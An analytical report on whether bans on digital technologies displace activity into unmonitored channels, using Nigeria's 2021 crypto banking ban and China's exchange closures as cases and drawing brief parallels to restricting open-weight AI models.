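# Do Outright Bans on Digital Technologies Push Activity into Unmonitored Channels?

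## What a ban can do to an activity, and how the result is measured

When a government bans a digital technology, some people stop using it, some move their business abroad, and some continue through channels the authorities cannot monitor. Cryptocurrency, digital money whose transfers are recorded in a shared public ledger instead of a bank's books, has a long history of such bans. China, India and Nigeria have each restricted it. Between them, they have closed bank accounts and exchanges, shut down mining machines, blocked foreign websites and made domestic trading more expensive. The same question of how people respond arises for AI, where a government might ban models that anyone can download or limit access to the computing power behind them.

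A government that bans an activity usually wants less of it, but also wants to monitor whatever remains, because tax collection, fraud cases and early warning of a financial crisis depend on that. These aims can conflict. In a joint paper of September 2023, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the large economies, warned that blanket bans on cryptocurrency are costly to enforce, give people more reason to evade the rules, and can drive activity into other countries. The strength of each effect depends on what the ban closes and what people can use instead.

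### What governments restrict

Financial rules mostly bind firms. The duty to check customers generally falls on intermediaries, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering. A transfer between two people who hold their own funds involves no intermediary. A channel is monitored if some firm must identify its users and report to the authorities, and unmonitored if no firm has that duty or the authorities cannot reach any firm that does.

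The main monitored channel for cryptocurrency is the exchange, a company that matches buyers and sellers and usually holds their funds. Reuter (2025), in *Decrypting Crypto*, a study for the IMF, describes exchanges as the dominant way to turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency. That makes them a chokepoint: a firm, facility or product that most of an activity must pass through and that a government can reach. In peer-to-peer (P2P) trading, two people deal directly with each other. A website often matches them, but the buyer pays by ordinary bank transfer or in cash, and the bank sees only one person paying another. (The FATF uses "peer-to-peer" more narrowly, for transfers that involve no regulated firm at all.)

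After the trade, the buyer can leave the coins with an exchange or move them to a self-custodied wallet, an account whose keys are held by the user rather than a company. Many buyers want a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to match the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. A dollar stablecoin lets someone without a dollar bank account hold something close to dollars.

Bitcoin miners run computers that race to solve a mathematical puzzle. About every ten minutes, the winner confirms the latest batch of transactions and earns new bitcoin. Hashrate measures the computing power in the race, in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second, or EH/s. In AI, an open-weight model is one with trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) that anyone can download and run. Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run such models.

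An outright ban forbids an activity or service altogether, rather than licensing, taxing or supervising it. Governments also have several tools that stop short of this. A banking ban forbids banks to serve cryptocurrency businesses but leaves people free to own cryptocurrency; the IMF and the FSB class Nigeria's rule on banks as a "targeted restriction", not a blanket ban. A punitive tax leaves the activity legal but makes it expensive. India's 1% tax deducted at source (TDS) on each cryptocurrency sale is a low rate, but it adds up to a heavy charge for anyone who trades many times a day. A website block orders internet providers to cut off a site, but the service keeps running abroad. Users can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises their location by routing their traffic through a server elsewhere.

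### Where the activity goes

After any of these measures, each part of the old activity stops, moves abroad, moves to an unmonitored channel at home, or stays where it was. Activity counts as moving abroad only if the business itself leaves, as when a mining company ships its machines to another country. A resident who stays and trades on a foreign exchange that the home authorities cannot reach counts as having moved to an unmonitored channel. Displacement means either kind of move.

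The displacement ratio is the rise in unmonitored activity caused by a ban, divided by the fall in monitored activity it causes. In a hypothetical country, 100 units of cryptocurrency trade each month, 80 on monitored exchanges and 20 on unmonitored channels. After a ban, 10 units trade on monitored channels and 55 on unmonitored ones. Monitored activity has fallen by 70 and unmonitored activity has risen by 35, so the ratio is 35/70, or 50%. Total activity has fallen by 35%, but the share that the authorities can see has dropped from 80% to about 15% (10/65).

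The other 35 units may have stopped or gone abroad, and only data from other countries can settle which. A low ratio also does not guarantee good visibility. If nobody in the invented country had switched channels, 10 monitored units would have remained beside the original 20 unmonitored ones, and the visible share would still have fallen from 80% to a third. To keep it at 80%, the ban would have had to shrink the unmonitored trade from 20 units to 2.5, which is hard to do by closing exchanges.

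"Caused by the ban" is the demanding part of the definition. Cryptocurrency trading can double or halve within a year for reasons unrelated to any law, so a plain before-and-after comparison can mislead badly. Criminologists met the same problem when they asked whether policing one street merely moves burglars to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, proposed a weighted displacement quotient, which scales the figures by what happened in a comparison area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

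(Da/Ca − Db/Cb) / (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

where R is the area of the intervention, D the neighboring area that might receive displaced crime, C the comparison area, and a and b stand for after and before. Put monitored trading in place of R, unmonitored trading in place of D and a similar country without a ban in place of C, and the result is the displacement ratio with its sign reversed.

If trading in the comparison country grew by half over the same months, the invented country would have reached 120 monitored and 30 unmonitored units without its ban.

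| | Before the ban | After the ban | Expected after, without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 80 | 10 | 120 |
| Unmonitored | 20 | 55 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 150 |
| Visible share | 80% | 15% | 80% |

Relative to the last column, the ban removed 110 monitored units and added 25 unmonitored ones, so the ratio is 23% instead of 50%. If the market had shrunk by a quarter, the same raw figures would give a ratio of 80%.

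The comparison works only if the ban does not affect the comparison country, a condition that is hard to meet for cryptocurrency. When China cut the link between its currency and the Bitcoin exchanges, trading in Korean won rose by more than 25% and in Japanese yen by 20%, according to *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* (2022). An analyst who used South Korea as the benchmark would have counted some of China's displaced trade as normal growth and so underestimated the displacement ratio.

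Research in criminology also shows that displacement should be measured in each case, not assumed. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, they found the opposite, with crime also falling beyond the target. These percentages do not carry over to cryptocurrency, because a burglar facing a better lock is not much like a saver facing inflation.

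### Seeing what has moved

Activity that the state doesn't monitor can still be visible to outsiders. Most cryptocurrencies record transfers on a public blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read. The ledger lists wallet addresses instead of names, so Reuter calls the data pseudonymous rather than anonymous. Researchers can also study trades on some P2P websites. In *Decrypting New Age International Capital Flows*, Graf von Luckner, Reinhart and Rogoff (2023) analyzed 128 million trades from LocalBitcoins and Paxful, then the largest such sites. The trades totaled $19 billion and averaged $148. A tax office would still have had to match each trader to a taxpayer, and the IMF and the FSB describe that kind of matching as difficult and expensive.

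This kind of visibility depends on the platforms' survival. LocalBitcoins has shut, and the analytics firm Chainalysis has since dropped P2P trading from its index of cryptocurrency use, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grassroots Crypto Adoption Examined in Chainalysis Report Analyzing On-Chain and Off-Chain Data*. Conversely, regulators can find some transfers that outside analysts cannot see. When a customer sends coins to another customer of the same exchange, the blockchain does not record the transfer, but a regulator with power over the exchange can demand its books.

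Each measure of displacement therefore has its own blind spots. Trading volumes reported by the platforms are the simplest source, but exchanges have a motive to inflate them because a busy market attracts customers. *On Cross-Border Crypto Flows* (Cardozo, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) cites research estimating that wash trading, in which one party sells to itself, makes up over 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges. A ban that leaves only such exchanges may make the figures less reliable. P2P data understate activity because few sites share them.

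Blockchain tracing assigns wallets to firms or places and adds up the transfers between them. Bots that move funds back and forth inflate the totals, and the payments company Visa publishes stablecoin figures adjusted for this. Tracing does not capture trades inside an exchange or the bank payments at either end. Wallet locations are guesses of varying quality. Reuter trained a machine-learning model to predict which of five world regions a wallet belongs to, using clues such as its active hours and the exchanges it deals with. The model is right 65% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Tracing may also miss the flows a ban displaces. Cerutti, Chen and Hengge (2024), in *A Primer on Bitcoin Cross-Border Flows*, found that it is Bitcoin flows outside the blockchain that seem to track incentives to avoid controls on moving money abroad.

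Analysts use web traffic to estimate how much people in each country trade. If 10% of an exchange's visitors come from Brazil, they credit Brazil with 10% of its volume. This assumes that visitors trade similar amounts and do not hide their location, but a website block gives them a strong reason to hide it. For 2024, Reuter put gross stablecoin flows involving China at $153 billion, while Chainalysis's web-traffic method yielded $28 billion. Reuter's model has errors of its own, but the web-traffic figure is almost certainly too low, because people in China need a VPN to open the website of Binance, the exchange Reuter finds most important for the country. TRM Labs' *Q1 2026 Global Crypto Adoption Index* (2026) leaves Iran out of its country figures for the same reason. Chainalysis staff told Cardozo and colleagues that their method indicates trends and does not measure specific flows between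 countries. That defense is fair in normal times, but a ban that sends users to VPNs makes the trend unreliable too.

Estimates for Brazil disagree widely. Cardozo and colleagues compared the private estimates with the central bank's official figures, which come from foreign-exchange contracts. They expressed each as a share of what Brazilians spent on foreign stocks and bonds. By the end of the period, cryptocurrency purchases from abroad came to about 25% in the official data. Chainalysis's estimates implied 200 to 300%, and those of a rival firm, Crystal Intelligence, never exceeded 1.9%. Official records cover only money that passes through the financial system, so a banking ban would push them toward zero whatever people actually did.

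If bitcoin costs more in one country than on world markets, that is an indirect clue that buyers there cannot easily get it. Graf von Luckner, Koepke and Sgherri (2024), in *Crypto as a Marketplace for Capital Flight*, read such premiums as a sign of unmet demand for foreign currency and of tight capital controls. A premium that jumps after a ban could therefore reflect the ban or a currency crisis in the same month, and in either case it does not show how much people traded. Surveys are the only one of these measures in which people report whether they quit or switched. But respondents tend to keep quiet about conduct that has just become illegal, and few could say accurately how much they traded. Agreement between two rough measures with opposite biases is therefore better evidence than a single series that looks precise.

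### Four conditions that should govern displacement

People are likely to keep looking for another route if their reason for using a technology outlasts the ban. Someone who buys stablecoins because the local currency is losing value has the same reason to buy them the day after a ban, whereas a speculator can switch to shares or wait. The IMF and the FSB list high inflation, weak currencies, expensive cross-border payments and capital controls among the reasons for heavier use in poorer countries. Pakistan's experience suggests that such demand can survive a ban. Fortune (2023) reported that the country ranked eighth in Chainalysis's 2023 index although trading was formally illegal, and that the main motive was savers' fear of devaluation. The index may also have missed informal P2P trades.

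The substitute also has to be good enough for people to switch. Brazil taxes most transfers to accounts abroad at 0.38%, while LocalBitcoins charged 1% on a purchase and another 1% on a sale, and users had to find a willing counterparty, so hardly anyone in Brazil had reason to leave the banks. Once a government closes the bank route entirely, a P2P site that costs 2% looks cheap. P2P trading grew in Nigeria under these conditions.

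The visibility of the substitute channel affects both how much activity moves there and how much harm results. People hesitate to move to a channel where the police can find them, and the authorities can count those who do. A stablecoin issuer can see every transfer of its coin on the blockchain and can often freeze a wallet, so some control remains even without an exchange. But the FATF notes that freezes of a dollar stablecoin in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranian users toward another that has no freeze function.

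Finally, some activities need large physical facilities. An industrial Bitcoin mine, unlike a wallet, needs a building, cooling and a heavy power supply, and an inspector can find it through its electricity bill. A ban on such an activity should leave less of it hidden at home and send more of it abroad. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* describes that pattern in China, where recorded mining dropped to zero in the summer of 2021 while the United States and Kazakhstan gained the most. Inspectors could find a large data center the same way, but the parameters of an open-weight model fit on a portable drive, which is easier to hide.

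## Cutting cryptocurrency off from banks: Nigeria

On February 5, 2021, the Central Bank of Nigeria prohibited every bank and financial company it supervises from dealing in cryptocurrency or processing payments for exchanges. Its *Letter to All Deposit Money Banks* (2021) also required banks to identify customers who traded on an exchange or ran one, and to close their accounts immediately. A breach would bring "severe regulatory sanctions".

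The central bank described this as a reminder of an existing rule, which was only partly true. TheCable's *No going back on cryptocurrencies, CBN fires back at critics* reprints a statement from two days later, in which the bank said it "did not place any new restrictions", since it had issued a similar order in January 2017. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular to Banks and Other Financial Institutions on Virtual Currency Operations* (2017) did forbid banks to use, hold or trade virtual currencies themselves. But it let them keep exchanges as customers, provided the exchanges identified their users and monitored transactions well enough to guard against money laundering. Banks had to end the relationship if they found these controls inadequate, and had to report suspicious transactions to the country's financial intelligence unit.

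The 2021 letter made no exception for exchanges with good controls. Techpoint Africa's *Reviewing CBN's reasons for restricting cryptocurrency in Nigeria* makes the same comparison and adds that local exchanges such as Buycoins, Quidax and Bundle had strict identity checks. The firms that lost their bank accounts therefore included those most useful to tax offices and fraud investigators.

### What remained legal

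This was a banking ban, like the one India's central bank issued in 2018, not an outright ban. *The CBN Letter on Cryptocurrency* (2021), by the law firm Templars, explains that the order bound regulated financial institutions. No statute made it a crime for a private person to own or sell bitcoin. The month after the order, deputy governor Adamu Lamtek said the bank was "not discouraging people from trading" and had only closed the banking sector to cryptocurrency, according to CoinDesk's *Nigeria's Central Bank*.

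Ordinary users may understandably have been confused. In its February statement, the central bank had called the use of cryptocurrencies "a direct contravention of existing law". But in September 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates Nigeria's capital markets, had announced that it would treat digital assets as securities unless someone proved otherwise. Templars' *Navigating the Regulatory Headwinds for Crypto Exchanges in Nigeria* (2024) describes this policy. The SEC was preparing to register the exchanges that the central bank had just cut off from banks. In its *Press Release On Cryptocurrencies*, the SEC said it saw no contradiction.

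The central bank justified the ban by citing the risks of money laundering, terrorism financing and losses to small investors. Some Nigerians suspected another motive. During the 2020 protests against police brutality, the central bank had suspended the accounts of people linked to the movement, and protesters turned to cryptocurrency donations, according to New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cryptocurrency in Nigeria*. The episode showed many young people that banks could shut them out and that cryptocurrency gave them a way to manage without banks.

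### What a bank sees in a P2P trade

Before the ban, a customer who wanted bitcoin could send Nigerian naira from a bank account to a local exchange's account. The bank saw the exchange's name on the payment. The exchange knew who the customer was, what they had bought and, if they withdrew the coins, which wallet received them.

In a peer-to-peer trade on LocalBitcoins or Paxful, the seller kept bitcoin on the platform and advertised a price in naira. When a buyer accepted, the platform locked the coins in escrow so the seller could not withdraw them during the deal. The buyer then paid the seller by ordinary transfer between their personal bank accounts. Once the seller confirmed that the naira had arrived, the platform released the coins to the buyer.

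The banks at both ends of the payment still knew the account holders, the amount and the time, but they no longer knew that the payment was connected to cryptocurrency. They also could not see the price of the coins, the platform used or where the coins were sent.

LocalBitcoins had a complete record of the trade on its platform, but Nigeria could not easily get it, so the trade was unmonitored from Nigeria's point of view. Graf von Luckner and colleagues explain that both platforms stored their customers' bitcoin but never their ordinary money, which kept them outside most countries' banking rules. LocalBitcoins answered only to regulators in Finland, who would probably have helped with a serious crime, but not with routine requests from a developing country about people evading its currency controls.

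New Lines Magazine describes a 2023 case in which a 26-year-old trader, "Simeon", sold 349.5 units of the dollar stablecoin Tether on Binance's P2P market and received about 269,000 naira in his bank account. Days later the bank suspended the account. The money was part of 8 billion naira that hackers had stolen from Access Bank, one of the country's largest lenders, and investigators had followed it from account to account. Simeon told his bank that he had sold curtain fabric. The bank could still easily trace the stolen naira to him, but its own records did not show what he had sold or who received the coins.

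Banks could also look for patterns in account activity. On November 3, 2021, the central bank ordered them to freeze the accounts of individuals who traded cryptocurrency. *Nigerian Bitcoin P2P weekly trading volume drops by 43%* (Adesina, 2021) describes an internal memo in which one bank gave its staff 20 warning signs, such as payments from large numbers of unrelated people or a small business with implausibly high daily sales. Such signs can identify someone who trades all day, but they are much less likely to catch a person who buys $100 of bitcoin once a month, and they may wrongly flag a busy market stall.

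The Nigerian authorities could still restrict P2P trading through the banks, since most trades needed a bank transfer. According to Quartz, Paxful expected the volume of its Nigerian trades paid by bank transfer to rise 36% from 2020 to 2021. The ban was meant to separate banks from cryptocurrency, but it was followed by more bank transfers for cryptocurrency on Paxful, with less information attached to each.

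### The volume figures

Most reports on the ban's effect used the same data, which the website Useful Tulips compiled from bitcoin trades on Paxful and LocalBitcoins. Within a week, volume on the two sites had risen by 15.8%, to about $7.35 million (Adesina, *Nigeria dwarfs Africa in Bitcoin P2P amid CBN crypto ban*, 2021). In the first month, volume grew by about 15% and totaled $31 million (Nairametrics, *Nigerian Bitcoin P2P surges by 15% since CBN Crypto ban*, 2021). After 85 days, the increase was 27% and the total was $103 million (Nairametrics, *Nigerians increasingly using Bitcoin since CBN's Crypto ban*). Volume for the first half of the year was $204 million (CoinDesk, *Nigeria Is the Lion of Africa in Bitcoin P2P Trading*, 2021). On the ban's first anniversary, annual growth was 16% and volume was $400 million (Adesina, *Nigeria's Bitcoin P2P trading surge by 16% since CBN enforced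 crypto ban*, 2022).

These percentages have different starting points, and it is often unclear what period each one is compared with. Many people have nonetheless read them as proof that the ban pushed Nigerians into P2P trading. The volumes look flatter when converted to a common monthly rate.

| Period | Reported volume | Pace per 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| January and February 2021 | about $32 million a month | $32 million |
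| First week after the letter | $7.35 million | $32 million |
| First 85 days | $103 million | $36 million |
| First half of 2021 | $204 million | $34 million |
| August 2021 | over $44 million | $43 million |
| One week in November 2021 | $9.4 million | $40 million |
| First year after the letter | $400 million | $33 million |

The January, February and August figures come from Quartz. Trading rose in the spring and again in late summer, but the year's average was about the same as at the start of 2021. The 16% growth appears only in comparison with the year before, and by that measure the sites were already growing. Muvunyi (2021), in *Nigeria's crypto crackdown causes confusion*, reported that Nigerian bitcoin trading had increased by at least 19% a year since the 2017 circular. Growth was higher in some months. For example, the value traded in June 2021 was 25% higher than in June 2020,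 according to African Arguments' *"Is this the end?" Nigerian crypto-traders confront latest state hurdle*.

Increases in bitcoin's price also raise any trading volume counted in dollars. According to the central bank's statement, the price hit a record $42,000 on January 8, 2021, and was $28,800 about two weeks later. By late April it was around $55,000, which was 31% above the January peak and 91% above the January low. If dollar volume rose by 27% over roughly the same period, the number of bitcoin traded fell by between 3% and a third.

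Bitcoin isn't obviously the better unit, though. Someone who sends $100 to a relative needs $100 worth of bitcoin whatever the price, so dollars are the right measure for that person. But a speculator who sells the same coin at a higher price adds to the dollar volume without trading any more bitcoin than before.

Graf von Luckner and colleagues found plenty of the first kind of use. They searched the two sites' records for pairs of trades in exactly the same amount of bitcoin, to eight decimal places, within five hours of each other. Such a pair usually means that someone bought bitcoin in one place and promptly sold it in another to move money. At least 11% of all trades worldwide belonged to such pairs. Among the pairs in which both trades were in dollars, the most common route was between the United States and Nigeria, which accounted for 35%.

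The 43% fall in November 2021 is as hard to interpret as the earlier rises. Adesina attributed it partly to the order to freeze traders' accounts, which is plausible, since traders had reason to avoid attention. But volume fell to $9.4 million, which implies that it was $16.5 million the week before, more than twice the year's weekly average of $7.7 million. Even after the fall, it was above that average. One weekly figure cannot show whether the crackdown frightened people away or an exceptional week simply ended.

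### Comparison with other African countries

The same reports give volumes on the same two sites for Kenya and South Africa, which allows a rough check. In the first week after the letter, Nigerians traded 2.6 times as much as Kenyans ($2.86 million) and 3.1 times as much as South Africans ($2.38 million). Over the full year, they traded 2.5 times as much as Kenyans (just over $160 million) and 3.4 times as much as South Africans ($117 million). If Nigerians had kept moving to these sites in large numbers after the first week, their lead over both countries should have widened. It did not widen against Kenya, and it grew by about a tenth against South Africa.

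In the November week, however, Nigerian volume was 3.4 times Kenya's and 5.2 times South Africa's despite the freeze, so there may have been an autumn surge in Nigeria that doesn't show in the annual totals. The comparison also starts after the ban, so the baseline would already include any jump in the first few days. Trading in Kenya and South Africa also rose or fell for local reasons.

In data from Graf von Luckner and colleagues, Ghana stands out, like Nigeria, Venezuela and Argentina, as both a sender and a receiver of money moved through bitcoin. All four countries had strict controls on foreign currency. In Argentina, trading on LocalBitcoins grew in 2019 as the gap between the official and black-market exchange rates widened. Currency controls alone can evidently produce the kind of growth that commentators attributed to Nigeria's banking ban.

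There seems to be no econometric study that isolates the effect of the Nigerian letter. The data that Graf von Luckner and colleagues assembled include the currency and exact time of every trade, so a study could compare naira trades with those in Ghanaian cedis and Kenyan shillings in the weeks around February 5. It would still miss trades on platforms other than the two in the data.

### How large was the displacement?

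The published numbers allow a crude estimate of the displacement ratio on Paxful and LocalBitcoins. Techpoint Africa reported that Nigerians traded more than $400 million on local exchanges in 2020. Annual volume on Paxful and LocalBitcoins grew by 16% to $400 million, an increase of about $55 million. If the ban ended all trading on local exchanges, the ratio is 55/400, or about 14%. If P2P trading would have grown by 19% anyway, the ban added nothing to it, and the ratio is zero.

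Neither figure measures the country's true ratio. The local exchanges may have kept some of their trade, which would make the fall smaller and the ratio higher. More importantly, the two sites were a small part of the market. According to an article on Nordot, Nigerians' cryptocurrency receipts tripled between December 2020 and May 2021, to $2.4 billion, a figure that appears to come from Chainalysis. The two sites' volume for the first half of 2021 was less than a tenth of that. Paxful's chief executive, Ray Youssef, told Quartz that most P2P activity took place on WhatsApp and Telegram, for which there are no volume statistics.

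Youssef had a motive for saying so. He wanted Nigeria to license platforms like his and argued that traders would then leave the chat groups. Much of the evidence raises similar doubts. According to the Nordot article, Paxful's Nigerian business in 2020 was about $65 million a month, twice what Useful Tulips showed for both sites together at the start of 2021. The company may have counted more kinds of transaction. In a survey of 360 Nigerian investors by KuCoin, another exchange, nearly two-thirds bought cryptocurrency with ordinary money on P2P exchanges. There is no equivalent survey from before the ban, so the result doesn't show how many of them had switched.

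The evidence that people switched to P2P sites is nevertheless convincing, although no one can say how many did. Nigerians kept buying cryptocurrency after exchanges could no longer take naira through the banks, because P2P sites still could. "There was an initial shock, but water will always find its path", the blockchain consultant Adedeji Owonibi told Smith (2022), who covered the ban for S&P Global. Owonibi believed banks had lost fees as a result, while Access Bank said its revenue had not suffered. They could both be right, because a customer who pays another person instead of an exchange still needs a bank account.

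Some activity also stopped. Enogieru Osasenaga, a trader whom Muvunyi interviewed a week after the letter, could no longer send or receive payments for his business, although he expected to find a way around the ban within days. Jimi Ogbobine, a consultant in Lagos, told Smith that Nigerians abroad mostly preferred the official money-transfer companies because their relatives could not exchange cryptocurrency for naira at a bank. A manager at Paxful, by contrast, said remittances on the platform had increased considerably, but Paxful may have gained customers while total cryptocurrency remittances fell.

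### The naira and the shortage of dollars

Nigerians had strong reasons to want dollars in 2021, regardless of what the central bank did about exchanges. The price of oil, the country's main export, had fallen sharply, and dollars were scarce. Since July 2020, banks had been cutting the amount customers could spend abroad with their cards. Osasenaga's limit was $100, too little to import the electronic goods he sold. By June 2022 the naira had lost 60% of its late-2014 value against the dollar, and annual inflation was 16.5%. *Energy Demand Unawareness and the Popularity of Bitcoin* cites the high cost of sending money abroad through banks as another motive.

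In February 2022, Adesina reported that a dollar's worth of cryptocurrency cost about 580 naira on some P2P markets, over 40% more than at the official exchange rate. Most of this premium probably came from the dollar shortage rather than, as Adesina suggested, from Nigerians' willingness to pay to get around the banking ban. The official rate applied only to people who could obtain official dollars, and everyone else had to pay more, whether they bought cryptocurrency or cash. A better test of the ban would compare the price of a dollar's worth of cryptocurrency with the street price of a dollar bill, which already reflects the shortage. Graf von Luckner and colleagues found that these two prices move closely together in the countries where they could observe both, which makes a large additional premium on cryptocurrency unlikely.

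Most likely, the currency crisis and the worldwide boom in bitcoin determined how many Nigerians wanted cryptocurrency, while the ban determined how those who would have used a local exchange got it. A falling naira gives people a reason to buy stablecoins, but no reason to buy them from a stranger on a P2P site when a local exchange accepts bank transfers. The ban removed that option without making anyone want dollars more. The P2P volumes reflect both effects, so the percentages in the headlines overstate the ban's effect on those two sites.

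### Why the central bank reopened the accounts

The policy began to loosen before the central bank changed its position. In May 2022 the SEC issued rules allowing exchanges to register if they had at least 500 million naira in capital, about $1.2 million at the official rate. An exchange that met this requirement still could not have opened a bank account.

On December 22, 2023, the central bank removed that obstacle with guidelines for banks that serve "virtual asset service providers", meaning exchanges and similar firms. Tech Hive Advisory, a technology policy consultancy, attributes the change to the increase in P2P trading, which people were using to get around the ban. The central bank instead cited a worldwide trend toward regulating these firms and the FATF's standards, which require countries to supervise them.

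Both accounts are plausible. A regulator is unlikely to announce that the public has been ignoring its rule, so its silence about P2P trading proves little. But the government had another reason to act. In February 2023 the FATF had put Nigeria on its "grey list" of countries with weak defenses against money laundering, and a ban that left exchanges unsupervised did not help Nigeria get off the list.

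Under the guidelines, banks still could not trade cryptocurrency for themselves, and they could open accounts only for firms with an SEC license. As in the 2017 circular, an exchange could have a bank account if it knew its customers, but a regulator, rather than the bank, now judged whether it qualified. The reopening had no immediate practical effect because no exchange yet had the license. The SEC gave its first provisional approvals in August 2024, to two local exchanges, Quidax and Busha.

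### The campaign against Binance

President Bola Tinubu let the naira float in mid-2023, and within little more than a year it lost nearly 70% of its value against the dollar. Officials blamed cryptocurrency for part of the fall. When the naira reached a record low in February 2024, one of the president's advisers publicly called for a ban.

That month, two senior Binance employees came to Nigeria for talks at the authorities' invitation. Officials confiscated their passports and detained them. One escaped a few weeks later. The other, Tigran Gambaryan, remained in custody until October, when prosecutors dropped the case against him. The government accused the company of money laundering and tax evasion, and the central bank's governor, Olayemi Cardoso, said that $26 billion from untraceable sources had passed through Binance in a year. Binance removed the naira from its platform. In April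 alone, the anti-corruption agency froze more than 300 bank accounts on suspicion of illegal currency trading. In May the government announced plans to remove the naira from P2P platforms, according to MDWiki's *Cryptocurrency in Nigeria*. OKX, another large foreign exchange, left the country in July.

Cardoso's figure of $26 billion comes from an accusation, has not been audited, and covers a later year than the Useful Tulips series. But it is 65 times the $400 million that Nigerians traded on Paxful and LocalBitcoins in the first year of the ban. Even if the governor exaggerated tenfold, the two websites that most reporting relied on handled only a small part of the activity.

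The dispute also showed that the original ban had made it harder for the authorities to identify cryptocurrency users. In 2021 the central bank cut off local exchanges that checked identities. Three years later the authorities demanded the names of the most active Nigerian users from Binance, a foreign company, which refused to hand them over even though it had collected identity documents from many of its customers. A local exchange would have found it far harder to refuse because it had to obey Nigerian courts.

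### Did trading return to monitored firms?

The Investments and Securities Act of 2025 classed digital assets as securities and gave the SEC clear authority over the firms that trade them, settling the legal question that had divided the two regulators. By then, Nigeria had moved from cutting exchanges off from banks to licensing them, with criminal penalties for those that operate without permission.

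It is much less clear whether customers followed. LocalBitcoins shut down in early 2023, before the accounts reopened, so the old series cannot show whether P2P trading fell once people could use local exchanges again. There also seem to be no public figures on the share of Nigerian trading that licensed firms handle. Chambers and Partners' *Blockchain 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, still lists P2P trading and stablecoins among the most prominent uses of the technology in Nigeria.

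Traders will probably return to licensed exchanges slowly, if at all. P2P traders have regular partners and reputations on their current platforms, and a licensed exchange reports to authorities that were freezing traders' accounts only months after the reversal. Unlike the 2021 letter, the pressure on Binance affected a platform people were already using as a substitute, and some of them changed platforms again. More than a year after the sale, Simeon's bank account was still frozen, but he had opened another one and was trading on a different exchange.

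## Closing the exchanges: cryptocurrency trading in China

China first barred banks from dealing in cryptocurrency, as Nigeria later did, and over the next eight years it extended the ban to the whole business. In December 2013, regulators forbade financial institutions to trade bitcoin or treat it as a currency. People could still own bitcoin, and exchanges could stay open if they identified their users and followed other anti-money-laundering rules. *The Looming Threat of China* (Kaiser, Jurado and Ledger, 2018) describes how exchanges found loopholes and regulators closed some of them. Most exchanges eventually gave up their commercial bank accounts and turned to other financial channels.

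This banking ban did not shrink the recorded market. Chinese exchanges handled over half of the world's bitcoin trades at the end of 2013, and trades in yuan made up 98% of recorded volume in December 2016.

### From inspections to an outright ban

The authorities became stricter in January 2017. On January 19, news broke that a branch of the central bank had found "hidden risks" at BTCC, a large exchange. According to VoxEU, an economics website, the central bank said on February 9 that it had warned exchanges it could close those that broke the rules. The exchanges tightened their checks on customers and began charging for trades, which had been free. Two of the biggest stopped letting customers withdraw bitcoin.

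On September 4, 2017, the government banned initial coin offerings, in which a new venture raises money by selling its own digital tokens to the public. That month it also ordered the exchanges to shut. Early in 2018, it extended the ban to peer-to-peer trading and other deals outside exchanges, and the exchanges moved abroad.

The central bank and nine other bodies completed the ban with a notice dated September 15, 2021. Yang, Ge and colleagues (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, explain that it prohibited all cryptocurrency business in mainland China. Under the restrictions listed by Reed Smith, another law firm, firms may not open accounts or transfer funds for cryptocurrency businesses, internet companies may not host or advertise them, and no registered company may put "cryptocurrency" in its name. The authorities also shut down Bitcoin mining that year.

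The rules target businesses. They leave some room for private ownership, but owners have little legal protection because the authorities can treat related contracts as void.

On February 6, 2026, eight authorities replaced the 2021 notice with Notice No. 42 (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42*). The new notice kept the ban on trading, mostly in the old wording, and filled two gaps. It bars anyone, in China or elsewhere, from issuing a stablecoin tied to the yuan abroad without approval. It also covers tokenized assets, which the 2021 notice had not mentioned. These are blockchain records of a claim on something ordinary, such as a building or a loan. According to the law firm Fangda Partners, the new notice specifically allows tokenized assets for the first time but leaves many details open. On the same day, the securities regulator issued guidelines for tokens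 sold abroad and backed by assets in China. The government had therefore opened a supervised route for one kind of product without reopening the exchanges.

### The collapse of yuan trading

*Regulation Spillovers across Cryptocurrency Markets* (Borri and Shakhnov, 2020) is the main study of the 2017 measures. It adds up daily Bitcoin trading on several exchanges from January 2014 to July 2018, grouped by the currency that traders used, and compares volumes and prices before and after the "China shock", a term that covers both new rules and a harsher official attitude. The first phase of the shock ran from January 3 to April 27, 2017, and the second lasted until the end of the data.

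Borri (2025), in *Corporate Finance in the Age of Fintech*, recounts that the yuan's share of world volume fell from about 90% to less than 10% within a few days, and was close to zero by early 2018. Most of the recorded trade had therefore disappeared months before the government ordered the exchanges to close. Inspections, trading fees and the halt to withdrawals came before the collapse or in the months around it, so the September order mainly ended a market that was already small.

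Bitcoin trading rose sharply in Korean won, Japanese yen and US dollars, and on Chinese P2P sites. Bitcoin's relative price also rose in these markets. The rise in both price and volume suggests that more buyers had arrived. On the Chinese P2P sites, some of them were probably former exchange customers who accepted a higher price because they had few other places to buy.

The foreign increases are harder to interpret. Borri attributes them to trading businesses moving abroad and to Chinese investors reaching foreign exchanges through VPNs, which many already had for Google and Facebook. But the data record the currency of a trade, not the trader's nationality. A resident of China would have needed a way to pay in won, so many of the new buyers in Seoul may have been Korean. In Japan, a law recognizing bitcoin as a means of payment took effect on April 1, 2017, which could also explain some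 of the growth there. Borri considers the causal link clearest in the days around the shock and advises great caution about later changes.

### How much of the fall was real

Recorded trading volumes in China before 2017 were greatly inflated. Exchanges charged no trading fees and lowered withdrawal fees for customers who traded more, which gave people a reason to buy and sell the same coins repeatedly. Exchanges may also have reported fake trades. Kaiser and colleagues cite estimates that China's true share of the world market in December 2016 was between 50% and 85%, not the recorded 98%.

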